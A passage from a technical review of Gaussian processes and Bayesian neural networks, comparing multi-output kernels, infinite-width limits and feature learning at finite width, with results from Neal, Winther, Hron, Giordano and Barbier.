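A Gaussian process can be defined without a neural network, so one reply to Neal is to link the outputs directly. Bonilla and colleagues give outputs a and b the covariance D_ab k(x, x′), where k is an ordinary kernel and the matrix D describes how similar the tasks are. Correlated output weights lead to the same form, with ρ as the off-diagonal entry of D. *Dependent Gaussian Processes* (Boyle and Frean, 2004) builds coupled outputs by passing white noise through smoothing kernels. If two outputs come from the same noise through different kernels, one can be a blurred or shifted version of the other.

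Such links can make predictions much more accurate. Bonilla and colleagues predicted how much various sequences of code transformations would speed up 11 computer programs. They trained the model on between 16 and 128 of the 88,214 possible sequences for each program. Estimating D from these data gave a lower average error than using a separate Gaussian process for each program. The error fell by a factor of up to six on one program and rose on only one of the 11.

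But the links have no effect if the observations have no noise and every task has been observed at the same inputs. D then cancels out of the prediction formula, so the prediction for each task depends only on that task's own data. Bonilla and colleagues proved this and then found that geostatisticians already knew it. The links can help when the observations are noisy or when some tasks lack observations that others have.

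Even then, the benefit depends heavily on the strength of the correlation, ρ. *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression* (Ashton and Sollich, 2012) calculates the average error when the data come from the assumed prior. If there are two tasks and only the second has examples, the error on the first can't fall below a fraction 1 − ρ² of its prior variance, however many examples the second has. That fraction is 19% for ρ = 0.9 and 75% for ρ = 0.5. When both tasks have many examples, those from one help with the other only if ρ is close to 1, and this effect is strongest for smooth functions. With many tasks, the error first falls to a plateau through what the paper calls "collective learning", even for tasks with no examples yet. It falls further only once the number of examples is comparable to the number of tasks.

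With a common jump, knowing f_1 completely doesn't improve the best guess for f_2, which is still zero everywhere because the direction is unknown. But one observation of f_2 then determines nearly the whole function.

To let the relation between outputs change from place to place, Wilson and colleagues write each output as

f_a(x) = Σ_i W_ai(x) g_i(x)

where the functions g_i are common to all outputs, and every g_i and W_ai is an independent Gaussian process. The outputs are uncorrelated under this prior but not independent, because they are built from the same g_i, and the sign of the relation between them can vary with x. This is possible because products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian. It also requires the number of common functions to stay small. If that number went to infinity with the variance of each term shrinking in proportion, the central limit theorem would make the outputs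 independent again.

Wilson and colleagues tested the model on metal concentrations in the Swiss Jura. They predicted cadmium at 100 locations from cadmium at 259 others and from nickel and zinc at all 359. The model fitted the data best with two shared functions. The mean absolute error was 0.574 for a Gaussian process that used only cadmium, and 0.461 for one with fixed links of the kind Bonilla and colleagues use. Links that varied with location reduced the error to 0.404, but part of this gain came from taking logarithms of the data first. On the same data, another model with fixed links had an error of 0.425 with logarithms and 0.468 without, compared with 0.404 and 0.453 for the varying links. Most of the benefit therefore came from linking the outputs at all, rather than from letting the links vary.

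### Correlations between outputs at finite width

In a network of finite width, the data can link two outputs that are uncorrelated under the prior. If the output weights are fixed and the hidden units are random, the covariance between f_1(x) and f_2(x′) is (Σ_j v_j1 v_j2) E[h(x)h(x′)], so the overlap Σ_j v_j1 v_j2 acts as ρ. Under the prior with ω = 1, this overlap has mean zero and standard deviation H^(−1/2). The network therefore behaves somewhat like a Gaussian process with an unknown ρ, whose prior is more concentrated near zero the wider the network is.

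Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, calculated what the data do to the overlaps. They let the number of training examples P grow in proportion to the width, one of several alternatives to Neal's limit. For hidden units with an odd activation function, such as tanh, the network then predicts like a Gaussian process with covariance Q_ab K(x, x′). K is the infinite-width kernel, and Q is the matrix that minimises

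trace(Q) − log det(Q) − (2/H) log p(data | Q)

where p(data | Q) is the probability density that this Gaussian process gives to the observed outputs. The first two terms are smallest when Q is the identity matrix, which means no links. The last term favours links that explain the data. It is of order P/H, so it vanishes if the width grows while the amount of data stays fixed. The derivation treats certain sums over training examples as Gaussian, which Baglioni and colleagues justify only informally.

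Baglioni and colleagues checked the result by sampling from the posteriors of finite networks. One test used 1,000 greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had one output per class, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At a width of 10,000, the overlaps between the weights of different outputs were very small. At a width of 1,000, the overlaps between the weights for cars, ships and trucks were about −0.1, roughly three times their standard deviation under the prior. Theory and simulation agreed at both widths. Baglioni and colleagues attribute the negative sign to the similarity of the classes, because if cars and trucks produce similar values in the hidden units, their output weights have to oppose each other to tell them apart.

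The links did little to improve accuracy. Baglioni and colleagues also trained finite ReLU networks with Adam, a standard gradient method, and tuned the settings carefully. On two image data sets, these networks predicted about as well as the best infinite-width model, and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 when there were about 15 examples per hidden unit. The cancellation that Bonilla and colleagues describe may be part of the reason. Every training image has a target for all ten outputs, so without noise, the mean prediction would be the same for every Q. Tasks that have labels for different inputs would better test whether the sharing helps.

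### Sharing at the most probable weights

Weight decay, a common training method, penalises the sum of the squared weights. It finds the most probable weights under an independent Gaussian prior. Heiss and colleagues proved that weight decay lets outputs share hidden units at any width.

Take a ReLU unit with two output weights v_1 and v_2, and let u be the length of the vector of its input weights and bias. Multiplying the input weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing the output weights by it leaves the function unchanged. With the constant that makes the penalty smallest, the unit costs

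2u √(v_1² + v_2²)

Suppose the first output already uses this unit with v_1 = 1. If the second output also uses it, with v_2 = 0.1, the penalty grows by 2u × 0.005. A new unit with the same input weights would add 2u × 0.1, twenty times as much. The second output therefore tends to use units that the first one already uses.

Heiss and colleagues give an example with two inputs. In the first task, all six observations equal x_2. The second task has four observations, all at points where x_2 = 2x_1, so they don't determine which input matters. With a very weak penalty, a wide network trained on the second task alone learns (x_1 + 2x_2)/5. Trained on both tasks, it learns x_2/2 for the second, because the first task's data identify x_2 as the relevant input. The best fit never needs more hidden units than the number of outputs times the number of training examples, plus one. So a few units can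 produce the entire fitted function however wide the network is, whereas in a draw from the prior a few units almost never produce the entire function.

Their penalty keeps the same strength at every width H. Under Neal's scaling, the penalty on a given function instead grows as √H, so with a fixed noise level the most probable weights would eventually give a flat function.

Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior. In a wide network, nearly all of the posterior lies far from the most probable weights, at settings where very many units make small contributions. If the prior were correct, this average would have the lowest expected squared error of any prediction. Heiss and colleagues conclude that when weight decay predicts better than this average by sharing features between tasks, the Gaussian prior must be a poor description of the functions being learned.

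## What hidden units learn from data in a very wide network

With independent Gaussian priors and a fixed number of observations, the hidden units of a wide network hardly adapt to the data, even collectively. As the network widens, the posterior of the weights into the hidden units approaches their prior, and almost all of the learning happens in the output weights.

### A kernel that depends on the hidden units

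Take a network with one hidden layer and no output bias, and suppose the observations have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If we hold the hidden units fixed, the output is a Gaussian process at every width, even H = 1. Its covariance is the kernel given the hidden units, which came up earlier for deep networks:

K̂(x, x′) = (ω²/H) Σ_j h_j(x) h_j(x′)

The hat distinguishes the kernel K̂ from K, its average over the prior. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, points out that the input weights act as hyperparameters (adjustable numbers that determine the form) of K̂. In that sense, a finite network is a Gaussian process with a very large number of hyperparameters.

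The observed values t bear on the hidden units only through K̂. Averaging the likelihood over the output weights gives

p(hidden weights | t) ∝ p(hidden weights) × N(t; 0, K̂ + σ²I)

Here "hidden weights" means the biases and input weights of all the hidden units. The last factor is the density of the observations under a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K̂ + σ²I. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) uses the same relation for deep networks, with K̂ computed from the last hidden layer.

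As the network widens, the kernel K̂ converges to K by the law of large numbers. With step units that jump at uniformly distributed positions and ω = 1, K̂(0, 0.5) has mean zero and standard deviation H^(−1/2), which is 0.1 for 100 units and 0.01 for 10,000. In a very wide network, almost every draw of the hidden units therefore gives almost the same kernel, and so almost the same density for the observations. The posterior for the hidden units is proportional to their prior times this density, so it stays close to the prior.

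In the infinite-width limit, the prior gives probability one to a single kernel, so Bayes' rule can't change the kernel in response to data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) similarly criticises the limit for making the outputs independent, which it calls "an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs".

### How little one unit changes

Unit j contributes only (ω²/H) h_j(x) h_j(x′) to the kernel. If its values lie between −1 and +1, replacing it with any other such unit changes each entry of K̂ by at most 2ω²/H. For large H, the posterior of one unit's hidden weights is approximately its prior multiplied by

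exp( (ω²/2H) [ (Σ_i α_i h(x_i))² − Σ_i Σ_k h(x_i) (C⁻¹)_ik h(x_k) ] )

and renormalised, where C = K + σ²I and α = C⁻¹t. The first term in the square brackets is large for units whose values line up with the data, whether positively or negatively. The second counts against units that add variance to the outputs. Neither grows with H, so the whole factor tends to 1.

Suppose we observe −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 0.5 and x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The network has H step units. Under the prior, their jump positions are independent and uniform, and their output weights are Gaussian with standard deviation H^(−1/2). The function clearly rises somewhere between x = 0 and x = 0.5, so a network that learned features should move its jumps there.

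| Width H | Posterior probability that a given unit jumps left of 0.5 | Expected number of units on the left, in excess of H/2 | Standard deviation of that number under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.50005 | 0.49 | 50 |

If a network has only one hidden unit, that unit has to jump on the left to fit the data. In a wide network, the data raise the expected number of units that jump on the left by only about 0.5, however many units there are. At H = 10,000, this is a hundredth of the variation in that number under the prior. Yet the network still fits the observations well, with a posterior mean of 0.99 for f(0.5).

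*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves both halves of this for deep networks. It first shows that the posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process if the likelihood is a bounded, continuous function of the network's outputs, as it is for Gaussian noise and for the usual class probabilities. This follows because a posterior average is a prior average weighted by the likelihood and divided by a normalising constant, and both the weighted average and the constant converge if the prior does.

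They also show that the posterior of any finite set of weights, apart from the output bias, converges to the prior. To prove this, they fix the chosen weights at arbitrary values. The remaining weights still produce the same Gaussian process in the limit, because a finite number of units does not affect it. The likelihood, averaged over the remaining weights, therefore does not depend on the values chosen. The output bias is an exception because it adds directly to the output and is not scaled down as the network widens.

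To test the convergence of the functions without an approximate sampler, Hron and colleagues drew two million weight settings from the prior of a network with three hidden layers and kept each one with probability equal to its likelihood, scaled to be at most 1. This method is exact but rejects most settings. It kept 3,187 at a width of 1 and 8,596 at a width of 1,000. The means and covariances of the resulting functions approached those of the Gaussian process as the width grew. The test used a small data set because the method would keep almost no settings on a large one.

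### How the output weights learn

The function can change even if every weight keeps its prior, because the theorem covers any fixed number of weights, while the number in the network grows with its width. Hron and colleagues write that the theorem "tells us little about behaviour of *finite* BNNs" (Bayesian neural networks).

In the switch example with 10,000 units, about 5,000 jump on the left. The posterior mean of the output weight is about +0.0002 for those that jump upwards and about −0.0002 for those that jump downwards. The prior standard deviation is 0.01, so each mean shifts by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The probability that an upward-jumping unit on the left has a positive output weight rises from 50% to 50.8%. But all these shifts push the function in the same direction, and together they make it rise by almost 2 between x = 0 and x = 0.5.

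In general, with the hidden units fixed, the posterior mean of an output weight is

(ω²/H) Σ_i h_j(x_i) α_i

with α computed from K̂ in place of K. This is of order 1/H, much smaller than the prior spread of order H^(−1/2), but H such shifts add up to an output of ordinary size.

In 2022, Hron and colleagues turned this into a theorem about all the weights jointly. They subtract the posterior mean of the output weights given the hidden units, rescale the output weights by their posterior covariance, and leave the hidden weights unchanged. As every layer widens, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and this transformed posterior, which measures how much the two distributions differ, goes to zero. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise and a kernel that converges as described above.

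The transformation leaves the hidden weights unchanged, and ignoring some of the variables can't increase the divergence, so the joint posterior of all the hidden weights converges to their prior. This rules out many small changes adding up to a large one, which the 2020 result on finite sets of weights does not. Without the transformation, the divergence between the prior and the posterior converges to a positive number, which is the divergence between the Gaussian process prior and posterior. In this sense, the output weights account for everything the network has learned.

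The theorem also suggests a faster way to sample from the posterior, because the prior is much easier to explore. Hron and colleagues got up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples for the same number of steps. The gain was tenfold for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, it was tenfold only when the last hidden layer had at least about as many units as there were observations. So the width at which the hidden layer resembles its prior depends on the amount of data.

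The small shift in each output weight depends on what its hidden unit does. If we don't know whether a unit on the left jumps upwards or downwards, the mean of its output weight is still zero. Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, misses this dependence because it finds the best approximate posterior in which all the weights are independent. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, with Gaussian noise and odd activation functions such as tanh, the predictions of the best such approximation approach those of the prior as the width grows.

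Under independence, the mean contribution of a unit is E[v_j] E[h_j(x)]. With an odd activation function, both factors are zero under the prior, so both must change before the average output can. The divergence from the prior stays bounded as the network widens, which limits the sum of the H products to order H^(−1/2). If the activation function is not odd, E[h_j(x)] can differ from zero under the prior, and Coker and colleagues show that the best approximation then need not revert to the prior. Reverting to the prior is a failure of the approximation, since exact inference in the same network gives predictions like those of the limiting Gaussian process.

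### Aitchison's argument about representations

For Aitchison, the main problem is that the kernel K̂ is fixed. K̂ measures how similar the last hidden layer's representations of any two inputs are. If data can't change K̂, the network can't learn a better representation of its inputs, and each new task starts from the same one. In transfer learning, for instance, engineers train a network on a large set of labelled photographs such as ImageNet, then reuse its hidden layers for a task with few examples. An infinitely wide Bayesian network gains nothing from the first stage, because its last hidden layer would have the same kernel without it.

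Aitchison used the variance of the kernel under the prior to measure how much room the prior leaves for learning. In a deep linear network, where each unit outputs its total input unchanged, this variance is roughly proportional to the number of layers divided by the width. Samples of 10,000 networks from the prior agreed with the formula. A deeper network therefore has to be wider to leave equally little room for learning.

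A small experiment illustrates the consequences in linear networks with one hidden layer, 20 inputs of four numbers each, and ten outputs. Aitchison first generated data from networks with one, two or four hidden units and computed the evidence for networks of different widths. The evidence is the probability density that a network's prior assigns to the data. Both the evidence and predictive accuracy were highest at the true width. This had to happen on average, since the data came from one of the priors being compared.

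Two other versions are more informative because no prior in the comparison was correct. In one, the network that generated the data received inputs 100 times as large as those given to the networks being tested. In the other, it received only the first of the four inputs. Both versions had a best finite width, beyond which predictions got worse. In the infinite-width limit, the network is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian linear regression with a fixed prior, which can't adjust to the unusually large outputs or the three irrelevant inputs. A finite hidden layer can partly adjust to both.

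At any width, a prior with an unknown overall scale would address the first mismatch, and one with an unknown scale for each input would address the second. These experiments therefore don't show that fixing the mismatches requires a narrow layer.

Aitchison also looked at a ResNet trained to classify CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. Its last hidden layer gave similar values to images with the same label, and was very far from the representation in the corresponding infinite network. This is strong evidence that ordinary training changes representations. It is weaker evidence about Bayesian networks, because in Aitchison's linear theory the most probable weights show this change at every width, while samples from the posterior show less of it as the network widens relative to the number of outputs. This difference may also explain why researchers had not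 reported that wider networks classify worse under ordinary training, even though infinite Bayesian networks perform worse than finite networks.

*Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks* (2022) likewise attributes the limit's inflexibility to its fixed, deterministic kernels, and calculates the leading corrections at finite width. In the switch example, the posterior mean of K̂(0, 0.5) is about −1/H instead of zero, so the correction is present in any finite network but soon becomes negligible as H grows.

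### Small units can still learn together

Neal's argument is about the size of single units, and Aitchison's is about the whole layer. We call a unit interpretable if inspecting it tells us where the function changes. Four networks of step units show that a unit can be interpretable even when every unit is negligible, and that the hidden layer can learn something even when no unit is interpretable.

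| Prior on the hidden units | Is each unit negligible? | Is a single unit interpretable? | Do the data change the hidden layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 units, independent jumps | yes | no | hardly |
| 10,000 units, all jumping at one unknown place | yes | yes | yes |
| 10,000 units, unknown proportion jumping on the left | yes | barely | yes |
| One unit, jumping at a known place | no | yes | no |

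The second row is the earlier case of coinciding step units, each of which jumps where the function does. After the three observations of the switch, all 10,000 jumps almost certainly lie to the left of 0.5. The network has learned something about where the function jumps, and a person could find this out by inspecting any single unit.

In the third row, π is the chance that a unit jumps left of 0.5, and its prior is uniform between 0 and 1. The units are independent given π. The same three observations raise the expected value of π from 0.5 to about 0.75, so on average 7,500 units jump on the left instead of 5,000. This change is obvious only across many units, since one in four still jumps on the right. The layer as a whole therefore represents the feature "the function changes on the left", although no single unit does.

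In the last row, a single unit with a known jump has a large effect on the output, even though nothing in the hidden layer changes. Only the unit's output weight can be learned.

So something besides small size must prevent learning in the first row. The units are independent under the prior, which makes a shift in many of them at once very improbable. If 60% of the 10,000 units jumped on the left, the observations would be about 1.2 times as probable as under an even split, but a 60–40 split is about 10^87 times less probable under the prior than an even one. Even if every unit jumped on the left, the observations would be only 13 times as probable.

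As the network widens, the prior's penalty grows in proportion to H, while the benefit from a fixed set of observations stays the same. If the amount of data grows with the network, the benefit can grow along with the penalty. Changing how the weights scale with width can also let negligible units learn together, as in the feature-learning limit described in the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*.

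The second and third rows avoid the penalty by making the units dependent. When the units share an unknown quantity, changing it moves them all, and the prior penalty applies only once. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) treats deep networks whose weights are dependent under the prior. In these networks, the limiting kernel can remain random, and the limiting posterior is a mixture of Gaussians with different kernels. The data then change both the probabilities of the kernels and the distribution of the function given each kernel.

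### MacKay's question and adjustable kernels

In 1998 David MacKay, a physicist who had helped develop Bayesian methods for neural networks, asked how Gaussian processes could possibly replace the networks. *Recap*, an introduction to Gaussian processes, gives his question as "Have we thrown the baby out with the bathwater?", where the baby is the discovery of features.

One reply is that practitioners seldom use a completely fixed kernel. Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, uses kernels such as

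η² exp(−Σ_u ρ_u² (x_u − x′_u)²)

where η sets the size of the function's variation and each input u has its own ρ_u. If two cases differ by 1 in a single input, their correlation is 0.37 when that input's ρ is 1, and 0.9975 when it is 0.05. An input with a very small ρ therefore has almost no effect on the function. The modeller gives the ρ's a prior, and their posterior shows which inputs matter. The data enter through the log likelihood

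−½ log det C − ½ tᵀC⁻¹t − (n/2) log 2π

where C now includes the noise variance. The second term is small in size when the kernel fits the pattern of the observations. The first counts against kernels that spread their probability over a wide range of possible observations.

In 1998, Neal tried this on an artificial problem with three classes and four inputs, of which only the first two mattered. Points within a circle belonged to one class, and a straight line divided the rest into the other two. Neal added noise to all four inputs and used 400 cases for training. After about 50 iterations of a Markov chain simulation, the ρ's for the two irrelevant inputs had become much smaller than the others. The model misclassified 13% of 600 new cases, about the same as a comparable Bayesian neural network, and 19% when trained on 100 cases. Neal didn't report the error with fixed ρ's, so the example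 shows that a Gaussian process can find the relevant inputs but not how much this improves accuracy.

Wide networks can learn in much the same way. Suppose all the hidden units share an unknown standard deviation for their weights on input u. If that standard deviation is small, the input has little effect on any unit. The network can infer the standard deviation from data at any width, just as the data changed π in the example above. The hidden layer as a whole then learns which inputs matter, although each unit remains negligible. An adjustable kernel therefore preserves part of the feature learning, namely whatever structure all the units have in common.

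Fitting the kernel's ρ's, one for each input, can't capture structure that the modeller did not parameterise. Suppose a function depends only on the sum of ten inputs. All ten are relevant, so none of the ρ's can shrink to zero, and the kernel still treats two cases with the same sum as different if their individual inputs differ. One hidden unit with ten equal input weights can represent the sum directly. A more general kernel can weight combinations of inputs instead of single ones, but with ten inputs this takes 55 parameters instead of ten.

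The ρ's also apply everywhere, so they can't represent an input that matters in one region but not in another. That requires parameters with local effects, which Neal suggested as a remedy for jumps. He cites work by Gibbs (1997) that lets the scale of variation change from place to place.

One could keep adding parameters until the kernel could adapt to any feature a hidden unit might represent. Those parameters would need their own prior. If there were very many independent parameters, each with a small effect on the kernel, their effects would average out, and the data would again barely change the kernel.

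## How many more examples are needed without learned features

A network whose hidden layer barely responds to the data can still learn, but it may need more examples. The switch gives a first idea of how many. Without noise, a Gaussian process with the matched kernel makes the same best guesses as a single step unit with an unknown jump, and only its uncertainty is wrong.

The best guesses also differ when there is noise, for example with n evenly spaced observations between 0 and 1, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The Gaussian process has to average neighbouring observations to reduce the noise. It uses a window of the same width everywhere, because the weights in its prediction formula don't depend on the observed values. A wide window blurs the jump, and a narrow one lets in noise. The best compromise is a width of the order of 1/√n, which gives a mean squared error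 of about 1/√n. A model with one step unit assumes a single jump, so it can average all the observations on either side of it. The only remaining uncertainty is about the few observations nearest the jump, and the mean squared error is a small multiple of 1/n. To get the error down to 0.01, the Gaussian process needs about 10,000 observations and the step unit a few hundred. For an error of 0.001, the Gaussian process needs about a million and the step unit a few thousand.

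### Features that combine several inputs

With many inputs, the loss also depends on how many of them a feature combines. In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks* (2000), Winther worked this out for data generated by a network with d inputs and one layer of K hidden units. The inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The hidden units apply the S-shaped error function, their input weights are random and Gaussian, and their output weights are all K^(−1/2). Winther compared a Bayesian network that has the same K and the correct prior with a Gaussian process that uses Williams's kernel, which is the infinitely wide version of the same network.

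For such inputs, the kernel depends only on the average product of matching inputs, (1/d) Σ_i x_i x′_i, and can be expanded in powers of it. The s-th power corresponds to features of order s, which are products of s inputs, such as x_1 x_4 x_9 for s = 3. There are about d^s/s! of these products, and they share a fixed amount of prior variance, so each coefficient has a prior variance of order d^(−s). An estimate of a coefficient from n examples has a variance of about ε/n, where ε is the variance of the noise plus everything not yet learned. The estimate is informative only when ε/n is below the prior variance, so the Gaussian process needs on the order of d^s examples to learn features of order s.

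The finite network has far fewer unknowns. The d weights into a hidden unit determine that unit's contribution to every product of inputs. For example, its coefficient for x_1 x_4 x_9 is proportional to the product of its weights on those three inputs. The Gaussian process treats thousands of such coefficients as independent, although dK weights determine them all.

Winther calculated how the finite network's error falls with the number of examples. At first the network learns only a linear function, as the Gaussian process does, and all the hidden units' weight vectors have the same posterior mean. The two learners have the same error up to n = 2.51dK. There, the theory predicts a sudden jump to a solution in which each hidden unit aligns with a different unit of the true network. The network then learns all the nonlinear features together.

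The figure of 2.51 is for a network with d = 30, K = 5 and a noise variance of 0.01. This network has 150 input weights, so the jump comes at about 377 examples. The Gaussian process needs on the order of 30³ = 27,000 examples to learn cubic features, ignoring constants. With the constants from Winther's equations, it learns half of the cubic part's variance at about 6,300 examples, still 17 times as many as the finite network needs.

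The difference in accuracy is smaller than this ratio suggests. In this example, both learners fit the linear part early, and it accounts for about 95% of the variance of the noise-free output, so the jump affects only the other 5%.

The finite network's advantage also shrinks as K, the number of hidden units in the true network, grows. Its threshold rises in proportion to K, but Winther's theory predicts the same error for the Gaussian process whatever K is. Winther's simulations agreed with this surprisingly well, even for K = 1. With 30 inputs, the finite network and the Gaussian process would need the same number of examples at around K = 80.

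Winther's simulations of the finite network only partly matched the theory. They used a mean-field algorithm, which approximates the posterior average by treating certain distributions as Gaussian. The jump was abrupt in each of the 25 runs but came at different sample sizes, so the average error fell gradually. The algorithm also tended to get stuck in the linear solution beyond the predicted threshold. It reached the aligned solution only after Winther simplified it by replacing an estimate that leaves out the current example with one that includes it.

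### A limit that holds for every kernel

Perhaps a better kernel would avoid the loss. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, proved that for one natural class of functions, no kernel can. The class consists of functions of the form

f(x) = h(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d))

with inputs between 0 and 1, where h and the g's are functions of one variable whose slopes and values never exceed 1 in size. The class includes the earlier example of a function that depends only on the sum of ten inputs.

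The best possible method for this class has a worst-case error of order n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, however many inputs there are. Error here means the root mean squared difference from the true function. Giordano and colleagues show that for a Gaussian process with mean zero, the worst-case error can't fall faster than

n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d))

For three or more inputs, this rate is slower than n^(−1/3), and it approaches n^(−1/4) as d grows. For one family of kernels, which build functions from localised waves called wavelets, they prove a much slower limit of n^(−1/(2+d)). The table shows how many times more data each rate requires when d = 10, if the error follows the rate exactly.

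| Method | Error with 10 inputs | Extra data to halve the error | Extra data to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Any Gaussian process, at best | n^(−3/11) | 13 times | 4,600 times |
| Gaussian process built from wavelets, at best | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | 10^12 times |

*Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights* (2024) gives the best possible squared error for a function of d inputs with smoothness β as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). A bounded slope corresponds to β = 1, and taking the square root then gives the last rate, n^(−1/(2+d)). So the wavelet priors do no better on these highly structured functions than the best method does on functions with a bounded slope and no other structure.

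The proof of the general limit comes back to the fixed weights in the prediction formula. Any kernel has a set of basic functions into which its Gaussian process can be decomposed, each with an independent Gaussian coefficient. The posterior mean multiplies the observed value of each coefficient by

nλ/(nλ + 1)

where λ is the coefficient's prior variance. This factor doesn't depend on the data. Giordano and colleagues then divide the input space into m small cubes and consider m possible true functions, each a small pyramid in a different cube and zero elsewhere. Every pyramid has the form above. To recover whichever pyramid is the true one, the Gaussian process must leave about m coefficients free to vary, and the noise in those coefficients adds about m/n to the squared error. If it shrinks them instead, it flattens the pyramid. The limit comes from choosing m so that both options are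 about equally bad. A more flexible method could first find the pyramid and then ignore the noise in all the other cubes.

The limit holds for every kernel, so it covers infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian weights at any fixed depth. The posterior also has poor error bars, which are much wider than necessary if its spread is at least as large as its error, and miss the true function if its spread is smaller.

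The theorem applies mainly to very large samples, because its bound on the posterior mean requires n to be at least 2(d+2)!, which is 240 for three inputs but about 958 million for ten. The theorem also assumes that the modeller chooses the kernel without looking at the observed outputs. As Giordano and colleagues point out, it does not cover a Gaussian process that works on features learned beforehand. However, fitting a single kernel parameter may not be enough to avoid such limits. *Deep Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Inference in Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2023) proves a similar limit for functions observed only indirectly, and shows that it still holds when the parameter controlling the prior's roughness has its own prior.

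Being Bayesian or having infinitely many parameters doesn't cause the loss either. Deep Gaussian processes feed the output of one Gaussian process into another, and the resulting composition is no longer a Gaussian process. Giordano and colleagues cite a proof that these models reach the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, if their priors are carefully calibrated.

### Which hidden units the data can reveal

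Winther's jump is now called a specialisation transition. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to many kinds of hidden unit and to several layers. As in Winther's work, a random network generates the data, and the Bayesian learner has the same architecture and the correct prior. The width is proportional to the number of inputs d. The number of examples is proportional to d², which makes it comparable to the number of weights.

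Below the threshold, the learner's hidden units do not align with the true ones, and what it can learn depends on the activation function. With tanh units, it learns only the linear part of the function, so its error stays flat as the data increase and then drops suddenly at the threshold. With ReLU units, it can also learn the quadratic part, and it already predicts better than regression with a fixed kernel. Above the threshold, the units align and provide features of every order.

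*Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) puts the threshold at about 5.54d² examples for a ReLU network with half as many hidden units as inputs, equal output weights and a noise variance of 0.1. With 150 inputs, this is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 input weights, or 11 per weight. After the quadratic features, the next features of a ReLU unit are of order four. By Winther's rule, a Gaussian process would need on the order of 150⁴ examples, or about 500 million, to learn them.

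If the output weights are unequal, the units don't all specialise at once. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, found that the more strongly a hidden unit contributes to the output, the less data is needed to learn it. When the output weights have two possible magnitudes, there are two transitions, and the units with the larger weights specialise first.

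Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, give a condition for each unit separately. They consider one hidden layer that is no wider than the number of inputs, with odd activation functions such as tanh and a few others. Let v_i be the output weight of unit i, Δ the noise variance and ε the mean squared error of the best prediction from n examples. The data reveal the unit's input weights only if

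n v_i² / (d(Δ + ε)) > λ

The left side is a signal-to-noise ratio, in which the parts of the function that remain unlearned count as noise. The threshold λ depends only on the activation function. To find it, remove the activation's constant and linear parts, and let g(q) be the average product of what is left at two standard Gaussian totals with correlation q. Then λ is the point at which the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

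λ g(q) + q + log(1 − q)

jumps away from zero. The maximising q is the overlap between the unit's true weight vector and one drawn from the posterior, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means perfect alignment. For a purely cubic unit scaled to variance 1, g(q) = q³. In that case λ is about 1.46, and the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.65.

This condition links the number of examples to Neal's argument about the size of hidden units. In a network with independent Gaussian output weights and ω = 1, a typical v_i² is about 1/H. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about n/(dH(Δ + ε)), so the number of examples, n, has to grow in proportion to the number of input weights, dH. If n stays fixed while the width grows, the ratio goes to zero for every unit, including the largest, whose v_i² is at most about 2 ln(H)/H. Nguyen and Barbier don't derive their condition for networks much wider than the number of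 inputs, but the arithmetic suggests why a fixed data set can't reveal a negligible unit.

Fewer examples are needed if a few units are large. Suppose the output weights fall off as 1/i, so that the second unit has half the weight of the first and the third has a third. The number of units detectable from the data then grows as √(n/d), so four times as much data makes twice as many units detectable. The mean squared error falls as n^(−1/2) until every unit is detectable, and as 1/n after that. In both cases, the error is proportional to the number of detectable units times d/n.

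Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic, supported by simulations. The simulations started with the true weights for every unit that is learnable according to the theory, so they test the predicted errors and overlaps but not the predicted thresholds.

### Finding the aligned solution

Even when there are enough examples for exact Bayesian inference to find the aligned units, a practical algorithm may not find them. Winther expected Monte Carlo methods to get stuck in the linear solution, as the mean-field algorithm had. Barbier and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard way to sample from a posterior, starting from random weights. When the true output weights were all equal or took four values, the error fell quickly to the level possible without specialisation, then stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Training with Adam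 gave the same pattern.

In such cases, the finite network needs fewer examples only if it uses much more computing time. How hard the aligned solution is to reach may depend on the output weights. With Gaussian output weights, Barbier and colleagues found no clear evidence that it is hard to reach, but their tests were too small to settle the question. An infinitely wide network doesn't have this difficulty, because it makes its predictions with matrix algebra.

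### Comparisons on real data

In all these comparisons, a network of known size generated the data, which favours a learner with the same architecture. For real data, nobody knows the true function, and the infinite network often does well.

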